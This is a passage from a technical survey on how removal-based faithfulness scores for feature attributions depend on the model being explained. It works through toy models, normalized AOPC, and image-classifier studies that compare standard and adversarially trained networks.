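With p = 0.5 and three candidates, the formula gives 87.5 percent. But it covers only one applicant, and the lender must choose one model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing the best of 10 candidates helped most when the advice had a moderate chance of surviving, and helped little when that chance was close to 0 or 1.

### Is low cost a virtue of the explanation?

In the credit score example, "you need 10 more points" is accurate under the 610 rule, and "you need 60 more points" is just as accurate under the 660 rule. The applicant understands both rules equally well. A lender could reduce the required gain to one point by approving everyone at 601, which would make the rule more generous but no clearer. The size of the required change is a property of the decision rule. An explanation can be better or worse only in how well it identifies the easiest change that the rule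 allows and the applicant can make. Under the 660 rule, advice to gain 100 points would be worse than advice to gain 60.

Supporters of the fourth position can reply that recourse is meant to help people act, so advice that is too hard for anyone to follow has failed, even if it is accurate. This is a good reason for a lender choosing a model to consider how hard recourse would be for applicants, along with accuracy and resistance to gaming. It doesn't justify ranking film review classifiers by how easily their answers change, because nobody is seeking a different answer from them.

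Some people who are refused want to contest the decision rather than comply with it, and they need the model's actual reasons even when they can't act on them. König and colleagues describe someone refused entry to an event because a model links their country of origin to a high risk of Covid. Telling this person that a different country of origin would have lowered the predicted risk gives them grounds to object, even though they can't change where they come from.

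## How the model itself limits the score

Like the cost of recourse, a removal score depends on both the model and the quality of the explanation. To find out how much the model contributes, Edin and colleagues built four models small enough to work out the best possible explanation by hand.

### Four models with known answers

Each model has four inputs, which are 1 when present and 0 when removed. With all four present, every model outputs 1.0. Two of the models are weighted sums:

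f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Removing an input from a weighted sum lowers the output by exactly that input's weight, so the weights are a perfect attribution. To compute comprehensiveness, the tester removes the inputs in order from largest weight to smallest. The total loss for f₁ is 0.4 after one removal, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. For f₂ it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. For sufficiency, where a lower average is better, the tester starts from the smallest weight, and the averages are 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. So f₂ gets the better score on both measures, although both attributions are perfect.

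A flawed explanation of f₂ can even score higher than the perfect explanation of f₁. If an explanation wrongly ranks x₄ above x₃, the losses for f₂ are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.775.

Defenders of cross-model comparison can reply that f₂ deserves its higher score because it relies mostly on one input. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable but recommend measuring it separately, with entropy. If pᵢ is input i's share of the total attribution, then

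entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This measure is 0 when only one input contributes and 2 when four inputs contribute equally. It is about 1.85 for f₁ and 1.16 for f₂, so a developer can see that f₂ is more concentrated without concluding that its explanation is more faithful.

The other two models combine their inputs with logic gates. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is present, and an AND gate only if both are:

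f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

The effect of removing an input now depends on which other inputs remain, so the weights no longer provide a perfect attribution. Edin and colleagues instead tried every order of removal and kept the best scores. For each best score, the table shows one order that achieves it.

| Model | Score | Order of removal | Total loss after each step | Average |
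|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₃ (OR) | Best comprehensiveness | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 |
| f₄ (AND) | Best comprehensiveness | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |
| f₃ (OR) | Best sufficiency | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.325 |
| f₄ (AND) | Best sufficiency | x₃, x₄, x₁, x₂ | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.65 |

In f₃, the OR model, each input has a backup, so removing any single input leaves the output unchanged, whereas in f₄ it lowers the output by 0.3 or 0.7. The backups make f₃ more robust to removal, and for the same reason give it lower comprehensiveness and better sufficiency. Flip fidelity ranks the two models in the same order as comprehensiveness. If the answer changes when the output falls below 0.5, f₃ can score at most 0.5 and f₄ at most 0.75.

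The lowest AOPC that any order gives f₄, the AND model, is 0.65, which is also its best sufficiency. Its worst explanation therefore scores higher on comprehensiveness than the best explanation of the OR model, which scores 0.60. When the ranges of two models don't overlap, the explanations don't affect which model ranks higher on this score.

Backups are common in ordinary text. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", which stays positive after deleting any one of the three adjectives. Carton and colleagues tested for the same pattern by randomly masking a growing share of the words that people had highlighted as evidence. In film reviews and in comments with personal attacks, the highlighted words were often redundant. In tasks that compare a document with a question or a claim, the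 words more often mattered only in combination, and comprehensiveness tended to be higher. A removal score can therefore reflect the task as well as the model.

### Sufficient reasons and changing sets

Formal logic explains why backups have this effect. A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A changing set is a set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while the rest stay the same. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that if any input is removed, the remaining set no longer meets the definition.

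In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a general link between explanations and adversarial examples. If one set of feature values guarantees a prediction and another guarantees a different prediction, the two sets must disagree about at least one feature. Otherwise, a single input could match both sets, and the model would have to give two predictions for it. They also use this link to derive adversarial examples. Among the sets that guarantee a different prediction, they choose the one closest to the input, then copy all the other feature values from the input.

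*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) gives the version for a single input. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. The sufficient reasons for a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its changing sets, and the changing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. If a sufficient reason shared no member with a changing set, someone could change the prediction without altering anything in the reason, so the reason would not be sufficient.

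Suppose three committee members all vote yes and the majority decides. Any two yes votes guarantee approval, so the sufficient reasons are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. At least two votes must change to reverse the decision, so the changing sets are the same three pairs. Any two of these pairs share a member, but no single member is in all three. Member 1, for example, is missing from {2,3}. The table compares this rule with two others. It counts approval as 1, rejection as 0 and a removed vote as a no.

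| Rule for approval | Sufficient reasons | Changing sets | Comprehensiveness, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one yes | {1}, {2}, {3} | {1,2,3} | 0.33 |
| Majority | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 0.67 |
| Unanimity | {1,2,3} | {1}, {2}, {3} | 1.00 |

The votes are interchangeable, so every explanation gets the same score, whatever order of removal it gives. The difference between 0.33 and 1.00 comes entirely from the rule. Unanimity, the rule under which changing a single vote can overturn the result, gets the highest comprehensiveness score. The sufficiency scores are the same three values, but lower is better, so the ranking is reversed.

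*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes how researchers use the relation between sufficient reasons and changing sets to list all the explanations of a prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) illustrates the relation with a prediction that has one sufficient reason of two features and two changing sets of one feature each, as in an AND gate.

The relation also shows which explanations robustness makes longer. Suppose a review contains three words of praise, and any one of them would keep the classifier's answer positive no matter how many other words the tester masked. Every changing set must then include all three, which limits flip fidelity, but each sufficient reason is only one word long. A single reason is no longer a complete explanation, though. A reader who learns only that the classifier relied on "superb" might wrongly expect the answer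 to change without it.

Backups also create a problem for feature attribution itself. Edin and colleagues consider a test that requires the attributions of any removed inputs to add up to the resulting change in output. With x₁ OR x₂, removing either input alone changes nothing, so both attributions must be 0. But removing both changes the output by 1, so the attributions must also add up to 1, which is impossible. An AND gate fails the same test because removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The problem therefore comes from interactions between inputs and affects fragile models as well as robust ones.

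### One explanation, several models

Trained models can also score very differently when their explanations are identical. The most extreme case is the wrapper in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, which changes a classifier's output only when words are missing. On a set of film reviews, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than the 0.38 that LIME explanations scored without it.

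That wrapper exists only to inflate the score, so it shows how much a model can contribute but not how much ordinary models do. Carton and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by giving the same human-highlighted words to four kinds of classifier, including RoBERTa and two much simpler ones, logistic regression and random forests. RoBERTa was the most accurate overall and had better comprehensiveness scores, but its sufficiency scores were worse than those of both simpler classifiers in five of the six datasets.

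The highlighted words were identical, so the differences must come from the classifiers. One classifier may rely on those words more than another, which would be a real difference in how well the explanation fits. Or the classifiers may have different best attainable scores, as the toy models do. To separate these causes, a tester has to know the score limits for each model.

### Normalized AOPC

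Edin and colleagues proposed normalized AOPC for this purpose. For each model and text, the tester finds the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can give, and then computes

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Under the formula in Edin and colleagues' algorithm, the best possible value is 1 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. The definition in the text of their paper instead subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values between −1 and 0. The algorithm's formula matches their description, and the definition in the text does not. The version they published in 2025 contains the same mismatch.

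With this formula, the perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ both get a comprehensiveness of 1. The flawed explanation of f₂ gets (0.775 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 0.77, so it no longer scores higher than the perfect explanation of f₁.

The earlier correction by Carton and colleagues, which *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also adopted, would not have helped here. It divides the score by the drop in output when all the text is removed, and that drop is 1.0 for all four toy models, however they combine their inputs.

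Normalization also removes the advantage that AOPC gives to models that concentrate on few inputs. Chen and Ji's VMASK study, which trained classifiers to depend on fewer words, is one of the eleven studies that Edin and colleagues think may have reached misleading conclusions. The higher AOPC it reported could mean that the training raised the upper limit on the classifiers' scores, that LIME described the trained classifiers better, or both. A higher limit counts as success if the aim was to make the classifiers more concentrated, but it isn't evidence of more faithful explanations.

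### Searching for the limits

The exact version of normalized AOPC tries every order of removing the words. A text with N words has N! orders, which is 24 for four words and about 479 million for twelve. Edin and colleagues give N! as the number of times the model must run. Storing the outputs could in principle reduce the number of runs, because the score depends only on which words are missing at each step, and a twelve-word text has only 4,096 masked versions. But that number doubles with every extra word, so an exact search is still impractical for long texts.

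The faster version uses beam search, which builds removal orders one word at a time. At each step, it extends every order it has kept by each remaining word, then keeps only the B best results. One search keeps the orders with the largest drops to find the upper limit, and a second keeps those with the smallest drops to find the lower limit. This takes on the order of B × N² runs of the model, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With a beam of 5 and BERT running on an A100 data-center graphics processor, a text of 100 words took about a minute and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

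Edin and colleagues adapted the search from Zhou and Shah, who had used it to produce explanations. Zhou and Shah asked why researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality don't search directly for the explanation with the best score. They ran such a search for a RoBERTa classifier of short film reviews, maximizing comprehensiveness minus sufficiency with a beam size of 100.

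| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 |

LIME came within 8 percent of the best comprehensiveness that the search found, while a random order reached 29 percent of it. Without the random and best scores for comparison, it would be hard to tell that a score of 0.2 on this classifier is no better than random and that 0.7 is close to the maximum.

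An explanation tuned to a score may do well on it without being faithful. Zhou and Shah tested this by training classifiers on reviews they had altered so that certain words decided the label. When the deciding words were single insertions such as "terrible" or "excellent", the search ranked them at the top every time. When the label depended on small substitutions throughout the text, such as "a" or "the", the search recovered only 60 percent of them in one version of the test and 54 percent in another, compared with 65 and 62 percent for SHAP. A normalized comprehensiveness of 1 therefore means that no other order scores higher. An explanation with that score has usually, but not always, found the right words.

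In Zhou and Shah's experiment, one set of explanations had the best average on both scores. The gate models show that this isn't always possible. The only orders that give f₃ its best comprehensiveness remove x₁ and x₂ first, and they give a sufficiency of 0.40 instead of the best value, 0.325. Even for a model this simple, the best explanation depends on the score.

Beam search can also miss the true limits, and models with backups are the hardest case. On f₃, no first removal lowers the output, so all inputs are tied at the first step of a search with a beam of 1. If the search starts with x₃, it then removes x₄ and puts the upper limit at 0.40, when the true value is 0.60. An ordinary explanation could then get a normalized score well above 1, so a beam that is too narrow can make explanations of a removal-robust model look better than they are.

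Edin and colleagues guard against this by doubling the beam size until the limits stop changing. A beam size of 5 was enough for four of their datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect that the inputs to the AG-News classifiers interact, so several words must be removed together before the output changes.

### What changed in the experiments

Edin and colleagues computed ordinary and normalized AOPC for twelve public models, using eight attribution methods and five datasets. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and GPT-2. These date from 2018 and 2019, so their limits are a poor guide to those of current language models.

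On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, an exact search found that the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and about 0.8 for a BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model, and a comparison of their raw scores would mainly reflect their different limits. The difference in limits isn't due to architecture alone, because the BERT model was trained on Yelp reviews and the RoBERTa model on IMDB film reviews.

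The next table shows how much normalization changed the rankings on the longer texts. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The first two columns of figures compare rankings of models, and the last two compare rankings of attribution methods.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
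|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the rankings of models more than those of methods. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across all the datasets, but on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, normalization changed the sufficiency rankings of methods more than those of models. The large changes in model rankings were in sufficiency on Yelp and SST-2 and in comprehensiveness on AG-News. The comprehensiveness rankings of models changed rather little on the three review datasets. Only three models were trained on AG-News and three on SNLI, so the correlations for those datasets may be based on very few comparisons.

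Normalization seems to matter more for short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that most words in a long text often have no effect on a model's output, so many removal steps add nothing and different models' raw scores end up close to their limits and to each other.

The correlations for methods are high partly because, for one model and one text, normalization only shifts and stretches the scores, so it can't change which explanation ranks higher. Shanklin and colleagues treat two criteria as equivalent when they differ only by such a shift and stretch, even if the amounts depend on the model and the input. The ranking of methods can change only when scores are averaged over many texts, because each text has its own limits. Normalization can change the ranking of models even on a single text, and Edin and colleagues recommend normalizing even when two models differ only in their random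 seed.

One large difference between models remained on the longer Yelp reviews, where Edin and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on IMDB. With DecompX, an explanation method that follows each token's contribution through all the layers of the network, normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa. The other seven methods also did substantially better on BERT. So differences in the models' limits cannot fully explain why RoBERTa models tend to score lower, as they also did in the studies by Yoo and Qi and by Crothers and colleagues.

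Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well, such as the assumption that inputs act independently. If they are right, defenders can fairly say that this RoBERTa model is harder to explain with the available tools. That is a weaker claim than calling it less interpretable, since a better tool could explain it as well as the other model. The claim also covers only two models, tested on reviews unlike the ones they were trained on.

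### Robust models with almost no range

Normalization works badly for classifiers that barely react to missing words, which are the models the dispute is about. Their upper and lower AOPC limits are close together, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Suppose the limits are 0.010 and 0.014. An explanation with an AOPC of 0.011 gets a normalized score of 0.25, and one with 0.013 gets 0.75. A difference of 0.002 in average probability becomes a difference of 0.5 in the normalized score.

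When the limits are equal, the score is undefined, and the published algorithm has no rule for this case. The limits are equal for a classifier that gives the same output for every input, and also for the majority vote, whose output changes in the same way for every order. A low range therefore doesn't always indicate robustness. For example, the unanimity rule also has a range of zero, although one changed vote overturns it.

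A tester has no neutral way to handle texts where the range between the two limits is too small to use. Giving them a comprehensiveness score of 0 would bring back the penalty for robustness, while giving them a 1 would reward a model for texts on which good and bad explanations score about the same. Leaving them out would mean judging a robust model only on the texts where it is least robust. The most informative option is to publish the two limits and the share of these texts alongside the normalized score. The upper limit then shows how much removal can change the model's output, and the normalized score shows how close the explanation comes to the best removal order.

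Normalizing AOPC would be most useful for comparing a standard model with an adversarially trained version of the same model, but no one appears to have published normalized scores for such a pair. None of the twelve models that Edin and colleagues tested was adversarially trained. Yoo and Qi's A2T training raised BERT's AOPC on IMDB, but it may have done so by making BERT more sensitive to deletions or by making LIME's explanations more accurate. The normalized score would help distinguish the two, because it would have stayed about the same if only the upper limit had risen, but increased if the explanations had improved. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained a suitable pair, standard and adversarially trained versions of GPT-2, but compared the size of their internal circuits instead of their removal scores.

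## How confidence decides the ranking in image tests

Researchers have published ordinary removal scores for pairs of standard and adversarially trained image classifiers. Depending on the score, the adversarially trained classifiers look either easier or harder to explain.

### Twelve networks and four scores

The largest set of such results comes from Nourelahi and colleagues, who tested twelve networks trained on ImageNet. Ten were standard and adversarially trained ("robust") versions of five architectures. The other two were ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which mixes clean and attacked images.

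The study used nine attribution methods. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP are gradient-based. CAM and GradCAM combine the activity in a network's last convolutional layer into a coarse heatmap. RISE, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation and Extremal Perturbation hide or blur parts of the image and record how the output changes. For each architecture, the researchers chose 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust version classified correctly. They excluded images where the object filled more than half the frame, because these do little to separate good maps from bad ones.

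Two of the four scores were Deletion and Insertion. The other two were localization scores, which compare a map with a hand-drawn box around the object. The Pointing Game counts a map as correct if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the box. Weakly supervised localization turns the map into a second box and counts that box as correct if the two boxes' overlap is more than half of the area they cover together.

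The scores in the table are averages over eight methods, excluding CAM, which works on only three of the architectures. In each pair of figures, the standard network comes first. Confidence is the average probability the network assigned to its answer.

| Architecture | Confidence | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing Game, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.79, 0.41 | 0.074, 0.030 | 0.582, 0.333 | 78.0, 77.5 |
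| GoogLeNet | 0.78, 0.49 | 0.073, 0.051 | 0.632, 0.428 | 84.6, 84.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.89, 0.56 | 0.108, 0.057 | 0.727, 0.496 | 80.1, 84.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.135, 0.054 | 0.780, 0.579 | 80.4, 84.8 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.87, 0.41 | 0.086, 0.034 | 0.611, 0.338 | 83.4, 83.6 |

In all five pairs, the robust network has the better Deletion score and the standard network has the better Insertion score. A researcher would therefore report that robustness helps interpretability if they measured only Deletion, or that there is a trade-off between the two if they measured only Insertion.

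### Identical curves, opposite rankings

The disagreement arises mainly because robust networks are less confident. Let p₀ be a network's starting confidence, and let R be the area under its relative curve, which shows the fraction of that confidence left as the tester removes pixels. Then

Deletion = p₀ × R

AOPC = p₀ × (1 − R)

Suppose a standard and a robust ResNet-50 start at their average confidences of 0.89 and 0.56 and lose the same fraction of their confidence at every step, so that R is 0.3 for both.

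| Score | Standard | Robust | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.267 | 0.168 | Robust |
| AOPC | 0.623 | 0.392 | Standard |

The two scores rank the networks in opposite orders, although the relative curves are identical. Insertion, like AOPC, favors the standard network. If both networks recovered their confidence along the same relative curve, with an area of 0.8, Insertion would be 0.712 for the standard network and 0.448 for the robust one.

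The published scores follow this pattern closely. The rank correlation between mean confidence and mean Deletion score was 0.88 across networks, and the correlation across single images was 0.78. Sorting the ten networks in the table above by confidence gives their order on Deletion, except for a tie at 0.41 and a swap between the robust ResNet-50 and the robust DenseNet-161.

Nourelahi and colleagues also correlated the four scores with one another.

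| | Weakly supervised localization | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game | 0.82 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Weakly supervised localization | | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Insertion | | | 0.86 |

The 0.86 correlation between Insertion and Deletion scores is a sign that the two metrics conflict, because a high score is good on Insertion and bad on Deletion. A map that does well on one usually does badly on the other. The correlation was 0.90 on 2,000 random images, which included misclassified ones.

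The AdvProp networks help separate the effect of confidence from that of robustness, because they resisted most attacks but were about as confident as the standard ResNet-50, with mean confidences of 0.91 and 0.90. Their Deletion scores, 0.112 and 0.121, were slightly worse than the standard network's 0.108, while their Insertion scores, 0.778 and 0.796, were better than its 0.727. The robust networks that stayed confident therefore had no advantage on Deletion and no disadvantage on Insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare models whose confidence differs.

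### Dividing by the starting confidence

One fix is to divide each score by the network's starting confidence. In the worked example, both networks then correctly get the same scores, 0.3 for Deletion and 0.7 for AOPC.

Dividing the published averages by mean confidence gives a rough idea of what the repair would do to real results. (A proper correction would divide image by image.) The robust network now leads on Insertion in all five pairs and on Deletion in four, with GoogLeNet the exception. For ResNet-50, Deletion becomes 0.12 for the standard network and 0.10 for the robust one. The apparent trade-off on Insertion disappears, but the average conceals a difference between attribution methods. These are the ResNet-50 Insertion scores after division:

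| Attribution method | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| RISE | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The robust network does better than the standard one with the three gradient-based methods and Meaningful Perturbation, and worse with the other four methods. The Meaningful Perturbation result is hard to interpret because the researchers tuned the method separately for each network and chose 500 steps for the standard ResNet-50 and 10 for the robust one.

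Division removes only the difference in scale. The relative curve still depends on how robust a network is to missing pixels, so a robust network gets a worse Deletion score than a fragile one, no matter how good its explanation is.

Dividing by the starting confidence doesn't fully remove the effect of confidence either. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that a change in calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, can alter a removal score by itself. Suppose a two-class network's raw score for its answer is 6 points above its score for the other class, and the lead falls to 3 and then 1 as the tester removes two regions. Its confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.953 and then 0.731, so it retains an average of 84 percent of its starting confidence over the two removals. A second network's raw scores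 are exactly half the first's, so it gives the same answer to every picture. Its confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.818 and then 0.622, and it retains an average of 76 percent. The second network therefore gets the better relative Deletion score, although the two differ only in how they convert evidence into probabilities.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) computed Deletion for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and found that their ranking also depended heavily on what the tester put in place of the removed pixels. Dividing by the starting confidence can't correct this, because that confidence is measured on the intact image.

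Hesse and colleagues propose a score that ignores the size of the drops. They divide a picture into 16 patches, delete one patch at a time, and compute the rank correlation between the patches' attributions and the resulting drops in the network's raw score. Drops of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 count the same as drops of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so a network isn't penalized for reacting weakly. But if it hardly reacts at all, the ranking of the patches may be mostly noise.

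On this score, the best general-purpose attribution method reached only 0.25 for a ResNet-50. Deeper ResNets scored lower than shallower ones, and more accurate networks tended to score lower than less accurate ones. Hesse and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but their comparison included no adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show a trade-off with robustness. Extending it to such networks would take some care, because the method requires fine-tuning each network on pictures with missing patches, which might make a robust network less robust unless the fine-tuning also included adversarial attacks.

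### What the localization scores found

Localization scores don't use the network's confidence. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, robust networks scored better on localization only with gradient-based methods, and the differences for the other two groups of methods were not statistically significant.

| Attribution method | Pointing Game, standard | Pointing Game, robust | Weakly supervised localization, standard | Weakly supervised localization, robust |
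|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 64.5 | 86.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.3 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 |
| GradCAM | 92.0 | 92.0 | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| RISE | 93.2 | 92.1 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 91.3 | 90.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

The gradient-based advantage had exceptions on AlexNet, where integrated gradients and SHAP located the object slightly less well in the robust version. RISE was an exception in the other direction, because its weakly supervised localization improved in all five robust networks. But on random images, that gain almost vanished for ResNet-50 and became a loss for AlexNet and MobileNet-v2.

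Someone who only wants to locate the object has little reason to choose a robust network, because GradCAM on the standard ResNet-50 did better on both scores than gradients on the robust one. GradCAM also takes only 34 milliseconds per image, compared with about 8.5 seconds for RISE.

These results could mean that robust networks rely more on the object, or that gradients describe robust networks better. In the first case, GradCAM should show the difference too. It barely does, but it may have had little room to improve. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including modern vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. GradCAM and its relatives had the highest box-based scores on most networks. Using exact outlines instead of boxes, the researchers found that this advantage came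 largely from saturation, because a map can score near the maximum on a box without following the object closely.

In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) outlined the objects in 1,200 pictures by hand instead of using boxes. They divided the average attribution inside the outline by the average outside it. This ratio was higher for the adversarially trained network than for the standard one with five of six attribution methods, including GradCAM. The exception was guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive contributions.

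Santos and colleagues also grouped the pictures by the network's confidence. In the adversarially trained network, the ratio rose with confidence, and the rise was statistically significant for three of the methods. Confidence can therefore matter even for a localization score, because the pictures a network is sure about may also be the ones with the easiest objects to find. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may conflict with an earlier study that reported that adversarial training made networks more sensitive to the background, but they question its conclusions because it gave no estimates of uncertainty.

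As with the surgeons' markings on X-rays, a faithful map gets a low localization score if the network relies on something other than the object.

### EvalAttAI

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, tried to avoid the conflict between Deletion and Insertion by not removing pixels at all. They add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the picture and repeat this several times:

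xₛ₊₁ = xₛ + ε × a

Here xₛ is the picture after s steps, a is the attribution map and ε is 0.1. The faster the network's accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is considered to be. Networks are compared by dividing each accuracy by the accuracy that remains after adding random noise instead of a map.

The researchers tested three networks: a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, whose learned weights are probability distributions instead of fixed values. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from three sets of small medical images. No network was more explainable than the others across all methods and datasets. The Bayesian network scored best with plain gradients, one of the two best attribution methods on this score. The researchers concluded that robust networks may not be more explainable in general, even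 when their attribution maps look more sensible.

The design favors gradients. A small step along the map a changes a network's output by about

ε × ⟨g, a⟩

where g is the gradient and ⟨g, a⟩ is the sum of the products, pixel by pixel. Among maps of the same size, the gradient itself produces the largest change. Nielsen and colleagues had expected plain gradients to be the most faithful method because they come directly from the trained network, but a high score for gradients was likely whether or not that is true. GradCAM is at a disadvantage for a similar reason. Its maps have no negative values, so adding one only raises the pixel values in the highlighted region, which need not make the object harder to recognize. It came last for all three networks on CIFAR-10.

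EvalAttAI also penalizes adversarial robustness. A basic adversarial attack adds a gradient to the image, and a network that withstands the attack keeps its accuracy, which counts against the explanation.

Dividing by the accuracy under random noise can have the opposite effect for a network trained on noise. Suppose adding the map leaves two networks with 40 percent accuracy, while random noise leaves the standard one with 50 percent and the noise-trained one with 65 percent. Their scores are 0.80 and 0.62, where lower is better. The noise-trained network gets the better score because it handles noise well, even though the map affected both networks equally. The experiment included no adversarially trained network, so it cannot show how adversarial training affects explanations.

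### Image comparisons from 2026

Researchers still compare image models by raw removal scores. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used Deletion and Insertion to rank families of networks that inspect industrial products. A small vision transformer scored best on both, with 0.211 for Deletion and 0.693 for Insertion. Confidence alone can't explain this, because lower confidence improves Deletion and worsens Insertion. But the transformer's explanations came from Attention Rollout, which traces how information flows between patches and can't be applied to the convolutional networks in the comparison. The scores therefore reflect the explanation method as well as the network.

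In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) followed three architectures through training, none of them adversarially trained. They used CRAFT, a method that explains answers by visual concepts, such as a texture or a part of an object. As accuracy rose, removing the most important concepts changed the predictions of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny more, and the researchers concluded that the explanations had become more faithful. Confidence may account for part of this increase, since a barely trained network usually has low confidence, which can't fall far. The researchers also measured the correlation between attributed importance and the change in the output, which doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes. This correlation showed no consistent trend with accuracy.

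*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests adversarial training more directly, by comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of the same networks. It uses a removal score, ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbors, with some added noise, and tracks accuracy over many images instead of confidence. The table gives the resulting AOPC, with the standard network first in each pair.

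| Dataset | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Accuracy under attack, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.31 | 9.5, 67.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.49 | 4.8, 54.3 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.40 | 1.6, 12.2 |

The adversarially trained network scored higher in three of the six comparisons, the same in one and slightly lower in two. For each dataset, the test used 1,000 pictures that every network in the comparison classified correctly, so each network started at 100 percent accuracy. Differences in starting confidence therefore can't scale these scores up or down, although they do scale Deletion scores.

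Confidence can still affect how soon an answer changes, because a less confident network's top class may have a smaller lead over the next one. The higher CIFAR-10 scores could therefore mean that the maps were better or that removing pixels changed the adversarially trained network's answer more easily. Scores for removing pixels in random order would help distinguish these explanations, but the published table doesn't include them. The ImageNette result also provides little evidence about robust networks, since the network in that test still misclassified nearly 88 percent of attacked pictures.

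In the same study, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from 1 to 5 on whether they gave enough information to understand the network's decision. Maps from standard networks averaged 2.08, and those from adversarially trained networks averaged 2.99. These ratings don't depend on a removal test, but they measure how informative a map looks rather than how faithful it is. The students saw only gradient maps, and Nourelahi and colleagues had already found that robust networks have an advantage with maps of this kind.

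## Whether a masked input is a fair test

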